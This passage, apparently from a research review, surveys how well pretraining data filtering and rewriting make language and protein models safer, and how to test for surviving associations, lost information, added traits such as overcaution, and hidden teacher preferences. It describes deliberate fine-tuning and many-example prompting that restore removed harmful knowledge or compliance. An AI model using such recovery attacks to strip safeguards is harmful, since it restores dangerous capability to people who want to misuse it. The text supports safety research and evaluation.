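Results from protein models are less reassuring. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) studied ESM-2, a family of models that learn from protein sequences much as language models learn from text. Removing viral proteins from the training data made the models worse at predicting properties of viral proteins, especially those of viruses that infect people, but largely preserved their performance on other proteins.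 The effect grew with model size, from 8 million to 3 billion weights.

Fine-tuning on sequences from the removed virus families restored the lost performance. The cost rose with model size, but was still only about $80 of computing for the largest model. Maiwald and colleagues call filtering moderately effective but not durable against someone with modest resources and access to relevant data.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published the study in October 2026. AISI's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026) explains that developers have sometimes cited filtering as a reason they can safely release a model's weights. An $80 cost is a weak barrier for such a model. An earlier collaboration that included Scale, an AI data company, likewise found that harmful knowledge may persist in filtered biological models and that common techniques can recover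 it.

A difference in computing budgets probably doesn't explain why the language models resisted further training and the protein models did not. The attacks on the language models took about 17 hours on two advanced chips, or roughly $100 at an assumed $3 per chip-hour. The fine-tuning data may matter more. Maiwald and colleagues fine-tuned on the same kind of sequences they used to measure performance, so this training supplied almost exactly what the model had missed. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned on scientific papers and then asked questions, which requires a model to extract and use facts from prose. The protein models had also learned general patterns from other proteins, and the new training could build on these patterns. Neither study compares the two kinds of model directly, so these explanations are tentative.

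### Accidental return and deliberate recovery

A model can stay safe when a customer fine-tunes it on harmless data but still lose its safety when someone deliberately tries to restore the harmful behaviour. That person can choose training data for this purpose and keep trying.

O'Brien and colleagues argue that filtering works for knowledge because knowledge is precise and comes from a small share of documents. A propensity, such as rudeness or a willingness to comply, needs no rare facts, so a model can pick it up from almost anywhere. To test this, they attacked two of Maini and colleagues' smaller models, one with ordinary pretraining and one whose training text had been filtered for harmful content. The filtered model was only slightly more resistant to deliberate fine-tuning than the ordinary one, but much easier to mislead with a prompt full of examples of compliance. They did not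 test the model trained on rewritten pages this way.

The researchers had Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, rewrite the documents on biological threats so that their advanced facts became false, then mixed the altered documents into the last stage of pretraining. This slightly slowed relearning, as measured by multiple-choice questions. On the other tests it was more likely to raise the models' scores than to lower them, possibly because even false biology made the models familiar enough with the subject to guess well. The researchers found no convincing advantage over filtering alone.

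When rewriting is meant to make a model behave better, the evidence on whether removed behaviour returns by accident is encouraging but narrow. It comes mainly from fine-tuning SafeLM and closely related models, which have 1.7 billion weights, on one set of school mathematics problems. Customers also fine-tune models on legal documents, customer service conversations and fiction, any of which might weaken different habits. The result also does not hold for every kind of rewriting. In Li and colleagues' artificial world of drugs, where the rewritten warnings still stated the harmful facts, most attacks succeeded after benign fine-tuning.

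Deliberate attempts to restore the removed behaviour have been tested less. The main result comes from Li and colleagues, who fine-tuned SafeLM on harmful examples. The model then complied with most harmful requests, even with SafeBeam on. SafeLM's developers can reasonably say that teaching the model arithmetic probably won't undo most of its caution, but they can't say that its caution will survive someone who wants to remove it.

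## Tests that would detect each failure

A lower attack success rate (ASR) doesn't show whether rewriting has caused any of the four failures. When Maini and colleagues replaced raw web text with safe and rewritten pages, their model's ASR after benign fine-tuning fell from 38.8% to 33.6%. The safer model could still hold an old stereotype, lack useful facts or copy the rewriter's habits, and further fine-tuning might undo the gain. Each failure needs its own test, but a developer can run most of the tests on the same few trained models.

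### Looking for traces in the rewritten text

The least compute-intensive test for surviving associations requires training only a classifier, not a new language model. A developer runs, say, 10,000 harmful pages and 10,000 harmless ones through the same rewriter with the same instructions, then trains the classifier to identify, from the rewritten text alone, which pages were originally harmful. If the rewriter changed only the harmful pages, the classifier could score well just by recognising the rewriter's style.

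If the classifier's accuracy on new pages is near 50%, it found little trace of the original harm. If its accuracy is 80%, it can still detect which pages were rewritten from harmful ones, but it may be relying on a feature the developer wants to keep. A rewritten page about blackmail should still be about blackmail, for example, so the harmless pages should cover the same subjects, such as a charity's advice to blackmail victims. The developer can then read the rewrites that the classifier identified most confidently. If many resemble the calm story of the uneasy bookseller, the rewriter has removed insults but kept the prejudice.

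The developer should also hold out whole categories of harm. Maini and colleagues' refusal dialogues include harassment, fraud, malware, disinformation and privacy violations. The developer could train a classifier on rewrites from the first three and test it on the last two. If it still does well, the rewriter leaves a general trace, such as an extra warning on every page that was once harmful. If it does well only on the categories it was trained on, it has probably learned their vocabulary. The developer can check the finished model in a similar way, by leaving one category out of the rewritten pages and refusals and testing how the model handles requests in that category.

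This classifier checks one page at a time, so it can't detect a pattern across many pages that are harmless on their own, such as nearly every secretary in the corpus being "she". To find such patterns, the developer has to count words across the corpus or examine a model trained on it.

### Measuring how easily a probe finds the association

A probe's accuracy can be misleading, because a probe with enough examples can learn to predict almost anything. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, therefore also measured how much data a probe needs. They imagine that Alice and Bob both have a model's internal representations of some texts, but only Alice has the labels, such as "harmful" or "harmless". Alice wants to send Bob the labels in as few bits as possible. She needs fewer bits when the representations reveal the labels more clearly.

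Without a probe, sending n labels of K possible kinds takes n log₂ K bits. With a probe, Alice sends the first block of t₁ labels this way, and both of them train the same probe on it. She uses that probe to encode the second block, they retrain on both blocks, and so on. The total length is

L_online = t₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ p(correct label),

where the sum covers every label after the first block and p comes from the probe trained on the earlier blocks. Mendelson and Belinkov used this to define the compression score behind their finding that debiasing can make a bias easier to detect:

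compression = n log₂ K / L_online.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer probes two models for the difference between 400 harmful and 400 harmless pages. Each page has one of two labels, so sending all the labels without a probe takes one bit per page, or 800 bits.

| Pages, in order | Model A: bits per label | Model A: total bits | Model B: bits per label | Model B: total bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
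| First 100 | 1.00 | 100 | 1.00 | 100 |
| Next 100 | 0.80 | 80 | 0.95 | 95 |
| Next 200 | 0.50 | 100 | 0.80 | 160 |
| Last 400 | 0.30 | 120 | 0.30 | 120 |
| All 800 | | 400 | | 475 |

The compression is 800/400 = 2.0 for model A and 800/475 ≈ 1.7 for model B. By the end, the probe predicts the labels equally well for both models, but it needs fewer examples for model A, so model A represents the difference more clearly.

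Voita and Titov trained probes on ELMo, an older language model, to predict either a word's part of speech or a tag they had assigned to the word at random. In the lowest layer, the probe was more accurate on the random tags (96.3%) than on the real parts of speech (93.7%). But sending the random tags took 302,000 bits, compared with 173,000 for the parts of speech.

A compression score means little without a comparison. In Mendelson and Belinkov's test for overlapping words, even a model with random weights scored 1.4. A developer should therefore probe the model trained on rewritten text alongside an untrained model, one trained on the raw text and one trained on filtered text, using equal numbers of harmful and harmless pages. If the rewritten-text model scores close to the raw-text model and well above the filtered one, it still encodes the distinction between harmful and harmless pages,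 which is a failure only if the developer wanted to remove it from the model.

Another way to calculate the code length includes the bits needed to describe the probe itself. Voita and Titov found that the two methods agreed, but *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) cites evidence that sending the labels in blocks usually gives a tighter estimate. The block method also works with an ordinary probe.

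### Bias that returns when one layer changes

Compression can also expose debiasing that affects only a model's final layer, which turns its representations into an answer. In *How Gender Debiasing Affects Internal Model Representations, and Why It Matters*, Orgad, Goldfarb-Tarrant and Belinkov (2022) trained RoBERTa to predict people's occupations from biographies, after treating the biographies in several ways. They then retrained only the final layer on the original biographies.

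One measure of bias was the correlation between the share of women in an occupation and the model's advantage in recognising women over men in it. A value near 1 means that this advantage is greatest in the occupations with the most women.

| Treatment of the biographies | Compression of gender | Bias before retraining the final layer | Bias afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.12 | 0.76 | 0.78 |
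| Discard some, to balance the sexes in each occupation | 3.57 | 0.32 | 0.70 |
| Repeat some, to balance the sexes in each occupation | 8.52 | 0.73 | 0.81 |
| Remove names and gendered words | 1.70 | 0.70 | 0.71 |

Discarding biographies seemed to work best, but most of the bias returned when the final layer changed. The compression score was a warning sign, since it was only slightly lower than with no treatment. In another experiment, Orgad and colleagues trained only the final layer on the balanced biographies, which reduced the correlation to 0.15 without changing the representations underneath.

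A low compression score doesn't guarantee low bias, though. Removing gendered words produced the lowest compression, yet by this measure the bias hardly fell. The score was better at predicting how much bias would return than how much there was initially.

A probe also finds only what somebody has labelled. A developer who probes for gender will not discover a prejudice about caste.

### Choosing an independent judge

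The program that scores a model's output should not also be used in rewriting the model's training text. Shao and colleagues used Detoxify for both jobs. Jiang and colleagues separated the jobs better by having Gemini rewrite the 4chan posts and Perspective API score them.

Nobody will be able to repeat that measurement after December 31, 2026, when the Perspective API shuts down, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) describes the API as the de facto standard for measuring toxicity automatically and documents how much research came to depend on this one proprietary tool. A classifier that researchers can download and keep would be a safer choice for a long study. People should also label a sample of the output, especially where two classifiers disagree, because classifiers trained on similar labels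 can make the same mistakes.

### Testing for lost information

A quiz can measure lost information if a person or model that has not seen the rewrites writes the questions from the original pages. Jiang and colleagues' quiz on 4chan did not meet this condition because the rewriter wrote the questions. Their experiment with invented companies is a better pattern because they decided in advance which facts were public and which were private.

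Before seeing any results, someone should similarly sort the questions about harmful pages by whether they ask for facts to keep or facts to remove. For the Duluth postcard, the facts to keep would include the year, the city and the popularity of such postcards as souvenirs. For a page about a nerve agent, the facts to keep would include its effects on the body, and the facts to remove would include the steps for making it. If two people sort the questions independently, their disagreements will show where the instructions to the rewriter are unclear.

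The developer can then ask two models the questions. First, a model other than the newly trained one answers them using the rewritten page, which shows whether the page still contains the fact. Then the newly trained model answers them without the page, which shows whether it learned the fact. A fact might pass the first check and fail the second because the rewriter mentioned it only vaguely or because the model didn't see it often enough.

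For the second check, a developer needs to know how many answers the model could have picked up elsewhere. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model trained on the raw pages answers 60% of the questions about facts to keep, one trained without those pages answers 20%, and one trained on the rewrites answers 50%. The share of the learnable facts that survived is

(50 − 20) / (60 − 20) = 75%.

The developer should count false answers, such as an invented name for the next chief executive, separately from admissions of ignorance.

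A rewriter may also remove harmless information because it looks like something dangerous. Jiang and colleagues tested for this by putting the same number into two sentences, once as a private identifier, such as a driving licence number, and once as a harmless value, such as a scientific measurement. In about 20,000 sentences containing 108 kinds of personal detail, Gemini 1.5 Pro removed 99% of the private details on average. Its average precision was 80%, so roughly one in five of the numbers it changed was harmless. The commercial detector found only 53% of the private details, with a precision of 52%. A similar test for harmful content could mention the same chemical in a recipe for a weapon and in a safety notice for factory workers.

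To measure the loss of tone or dialect, which questions about facts can't detect, the developer can compare how well the models predict unedited text by different groups, as Welbl and colleagues did for African-American English. But the people who write the questions and choose these texts may overlook the same groups that the rewriter's designers did.

### Testing for added traits

A developer can test whether a habit came from the rewriter by running it on harmless text. If a model trained on rewritten recipes and sports reports becomes overcautious, the original harmful pages can't be the cause. The developer can then repeat the experiment with a rewriter from a different model family. A habit that appears with only one rewriter probably comes from that rewriter. If it appears with both, the rewriters may share a fault, or the instructions may be causing the habit, for example by asking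 for a disclaimer before every sensitive idea. Rerunning the test with different instructions would help distinguish these two explanations.

The developer should also give the rewriter the same tests as the model trained on its text. The tests could include questions about politics, religion and favourite animals, as well as harmless requests that sound dangerous. Maini and colleagues gave their models 300 such requests and had GPT-4o-mini classify the answers as helpful, compliant but unhelpful, partly refusing or fully refusing. Their safety-pretrained model did not refuse more often than the model with ordinary pretraining. Giving the same requests to Llama, the rewriter, would show whether any remaining refusals matched Llama's.

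These tests can find only the habits that somebody thinks to ask about. *Defence Against the Dark Arts of Distillation* (Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues, October 2026) introduced STIFLE (Shared Trait Identification From Learned Ensembles), a method for finding a trait that nobody has named. It assumes that a teacher model's hidden preference affects all its writing in much the same way, while the skills in that writing vary from task to task.

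The method starts with datasets that one teacher has written for several different tasks. It fine-tunes a separate copy of the same base model on each and records the change in the weights, Δ_j, for dataset j. It then calculates

û ∝ S⁻¹ Δ̄,

where Δ̄ is the average change and S describes how much the changes differ between datasets. Where directions vary independently, this divides the average change in each direction by its variance. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the change along the trait's direction averages 1 with a variance of 0.01, and the change along a skill's direction averages 5 with a variance of 4. The trait then gets a weight of 1/0.01 = 100 and the skill 5/4 = 1.25. The trait dominates the result even though the training changed the skill five times as much.

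Egan and colleagues proved that û points close to the trait if the trait varies much less between datasets, relative to its average, than any shared skill does. The proof also assumes that the trait's strength is unrelated to how much each task uses those skills.

The researchers tested STIFLE on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a model with about 7 billion weights. They instructed the teacher to prefer a certain animal and had it write text for ten tasks, including number sequences, lists of names or minerals, code and news summaries. They then filtered out references to the animal and fine-tuned a copy of the model, the student, on each dataset. The preference passed to the student in every task, but not for every animal. Summaries by a teacher instructed to prefer whales made the student choose whales almost every time, while summaries by a teacher instructed to prefer giraffes had no effect.

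For each task, they calculated the trait's direction from the other nine datasets and removed some of it from the student:

new weights = base weights + Δ − α⟨Δ, û⟩û.

Here ⟨Δ, û⟩ is the size of the change along û, so α = 0 leaves the student unchanged and α = 1 removes all of the change along û. In every case they tested, some value of α up to 1 removed the preference while keeping the student's performance on the task.

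At larger values of α, between about 5 and 8, the student mentioned the animal even when asked something unrelated, such as the capital of France. A developer could therefore notice the animal by reading the answers, without suspecting it beforehand. But values above 1 push the weights the opposite way along û, and in this range the student also named the animal as its least favourite, so the answers don't clearly show whether the teacher liked or disliked it. At still higher values, the student wrote nonsense.

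STIFLE always returns some direction, even when there is no hidden trait, so someone has to check what the direction does. Egan and colleagues tested it only on animal preferences, in one base model with small LoRA additions to the weights. They did not test backdoors or other traits that appear only in certain situations. The teacher and student in their experiments also started as the same model.

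A developer could examine a rewriter this way by having it rewrite ten very different collections of text, then fine-tuning copies of the rewriter's own base model on them. The most consistent change across the copies might be the rewriter's tidy prose style rather than a hidden preference. Excessive caution would also be hard to isolate if the rewriting instructions ask for caution, because it would then be part of the task. A clean result from STIFLE would be reassuring about hidden preferences that affect everything the rewriter writes, but not about its mistakes in judging individual pages.

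### Testing whether the behaviour returns

A test for returning behaviour should measure a model repeatedly during later training, because two models with the same final score may have reached it at very different speeds. Maini and colleagues measured their models before and after training them on school mathematics. Measuring after 10, 30, 100, 300 and 1,000 training steps would show when the models' caution starts to decline and whether it is still declining at the end.

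The developer should plot the same curve for a model that never saw the harmful material. If both models learn the behaviour at the same speed, the later data is probably teaching it from scratch. If the model trained on rewritten text learns it much faster, it has probably kept something from that text that helps. Suppose, with invented numbers, that this model complies with 30% of harmful requests after 200 steps, while the other needs 2,000 steps to reach that rate. Rewriting would then have left a large head start, even if the two models were equally safe at the beginning.

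Training the model on different kinds of data helps identify the cause of a failure. Training on mathematics shows whether old behaviour resurfaces, training on harmless text about the same subject shows whether leftover associations bring it back, and training on harmful examples shows how much effort a deliberate attack requires. The developer should use several datasets of each kind.

Retraining only the final layer, as Orgad and colleagues did, is a quicker check. In a coreference system, swapping gendered terms in the fine-tuning data had reduced the performance gap between stereotyped and anti-stereotyped sentences from 6.63 points to 2.30. Most of this debiasing lasted when they retrained the final layer on the original data. The gap rose to 3.67, compared with 6.07 for the untreated system after the same retraining.

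For a rare subject such as biological weapons, filtering can remove nearly all the relevant material from a model's training data. It can't do the same for general behaviour, because almost any corpus contains people complying with requests. Even a flat curve applies only to the data and number of steps the developer tried.

### One experiment with five versions of a corpus

A developer can combine these tests by training models on five versions of the same corpus. A classifier first marks the harmful pages. The developer then picks harmless pages at random until they contain as much text as the harmful ones, and uses this sample throughout.

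| Version of the corpus | Harmful pages | Random sample of harmless pages |
|---|---|---|
| Raw | Keep | Keep |
| Filtered | Delete | Keep |
| Rewritten | Rewrite | Keep |
| Harmless text rewritten | Keep | Rewrite |
| Random deletion | Keep | Delete |

All five models then go through the same safety training, the same tests and the same later fine-tuning.

| Failure | Main comparison | Sign of trouble |
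|---|---|---|
| Surviving associations | Rewritten against filtered, after subtracting the effect of adding rewritten harmless text | Rewritten harmful pages bring back more of the association than rewritten harmless pages do |
| Lost information | Rewritten against raw, with filtered as the minimum | The model answers fewer questions about facts to keep |
| Added traits | Harmless text rewritten against raw | The model acquires a habit that the raw-text model lacks |
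| Return after further training | Rewritten against filtered, at each step of later training | The behaviour returns sooner in the model trained on rewritten text |

Comparing only the rewritten and filtered versions would not isolate surviving associations. The rewritten version contains more text than the filtered one, and the extra text is in the rewriter's style. The two versions with altered harmless text correct for both differences:

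(rewritten − filtered) − (harmless text rewritten − random deletion).

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a model's bias score is 57 when the harmful pages are rewritten and 55 when they are filtered out. If the score is 60.5 when the harmless sample is rewritten and 60 when it is deleted, then adding text in the rewriter's style accounts for 0.5 of the 2-point difference. The other 1.5 points probably come from what survived rewriting in the harmful pages. This calculation assumes that the effects add up. It also doesn't account for any trait that the rewriter adds only to harmful pages, so the developer should train a sixth model using a second rewriter.

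*Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* comes close to this design. It compares rewriting toxic sentences, deleting toxic sentences, and deleting harmless sentences, and lacks only a version that rewrites harmless sentences.

### How many prompts and training runs

The developer needs enough test prompts to tell a real difference from luck. Suppose the aim is to distinguish an ASR of 38.8% from one of 33.6%, with an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real (the test's power) and a 5% chance of a false alarm if it isn't. The number of prompts for each model is

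n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)².

The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 correspond to the 5% false-alarm rate and the 80% power. With p₁ = 0.388 and p₂ = 0.336, the part in square brackets is 0.461 and the squared difference is 0.0027, so n is roughly 1,340. The prompts have to be independent, because the developer learns much less from ten ways of asking how to pick a lock than from requests for ten different kinds of harm.

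Some of the comparisons above need more prompts. Dividing the 5% risk of a false alarm among four planned comparisons raises the number to about 1,900 per model. The calculation for surviving associations uses four models instead of two, which roughly doubles the variance. Detecting a difference of the same size then takes about 2,700 prompts per model, even without dividing the false-alarm risk. Giving every model the same prompts and comparing their answers prompt by prompt could reduce these numbers.

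Testing more prompts can't show whether a difference would appear again if someone repeated the training. Models trained on the same text with different random starting points can behave differently, and 1,340 prompts on one model test only one training run. If the ASR had a standard deviation of 3 percentage points between runs, the gap between two single runs would have a standard deviation of about 4 points through chance alone. Detecting a true gap of 5.2 points would then take about six runs of each version, or 30 runs in all.

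The 3-point figure is a guess. Results barely varied between the BabyLM study's repeated CDA runs, but those runs measured bias, not compliance with harmful requests. A developer should therefore start with a few repeated runs on the raw text and use the variation between them to plan the rest.

### Whether small models are a good guide

Thirty training runs are practical only with small models. Each run in the BabyLM study took about 30 hours on one graphics processor, so thirty would take about 900 hours of processor time, less than training BERT twice.

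The BabyLM researchers compared how several debiasing methods changed the bias and performance of BERT and of their small model. The changes in the two models had a correlation of 0.981. That is encouraging, but the statistic is based on the combination of bias and performance that agrees best between the models, so it tends to be high when only a few methods are compared. A version of the small model trained for far longer had a correlation with BERT of only 0.796. BERT is also tiny by today's standards and doesn't hold conversations.

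The choice of measurement may matter even more than the size of the model. The BabyLM researchers measured their models' preference for stereotyped sentences, partly because the models weren't capable enough for more realistic tasks. This is an intrinsic measure, which examines the model itself. An applied measure examines how the model treats people when it is used, such as whether it recognises female surgeons as often as male ones.

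In *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020) tested whether bias measured in word vectors predicts bias in the systems that use them. They made some English and Spanish word vectors more biased and others less so, either by changing the balance of the training text or by adjusting the finished vectors. They then used the vectors in hundreds of systems for coreference and hate speech detection.

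They found no correlation that held across tasks and languages. Coreference systems built on one kind of vector showed a moderate positive correlation, but most other conditions showed none, and a few showed a negative one. Even unmodified vectors could give opposite biases. The English system was 10 percentage points more precise in detecting hate speech against men than against women when its vectors were made with one standard method, but 4 points less precise when they were made with another.

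Later work suggests that some of the mismatch comes from measuring different things. *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings* (2024) repeated the comparison using words taken from the applied tests and found moderate to high correlations for coreference but little or none for hate speech. Vectors with no measured bias still led to a gap of about 0.1 in the coreference system's score. Conversely, in *Choose Your Lenses* (2022), a strong correlation disappeared (r² = 0.025) when the researchers took the intrinsic measurement on a different dataset from the applied one.

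Probe compression predicted bias better than a word-association test in Orgad and colleagues' coreference experiments, explaining 82% of the variation in the gap between stereotyped and anti-stereotyped sentences, compared with 25% for the word-association test. But it explained only 5% of the variation in one measure of bias in predicting occupations, rising to 45% after they retrained the final layer. *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (2026) observes that researchers increasingly treat bias as "a family of context-dependent measurements", so a good result on one doesn't guarantee a good result on another.

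Safety tests have the same weakness. Li and colleagues' attack with nonsense words showed that an answer can be safe without being a refusal, so counting refusals, though easy, can miss safe answers. A small model may also fail to help with a harmful task because it is incompetent, which would make rewriting look more effective than it is. A developer should run the five versions at several sizes and check whether the differences between them shrink, grow or change direction. Experts should then judge the models of the largest affordable size on whether their answers would help someone do harm, and whether people from different groups get equally good answers to ordinary requests.
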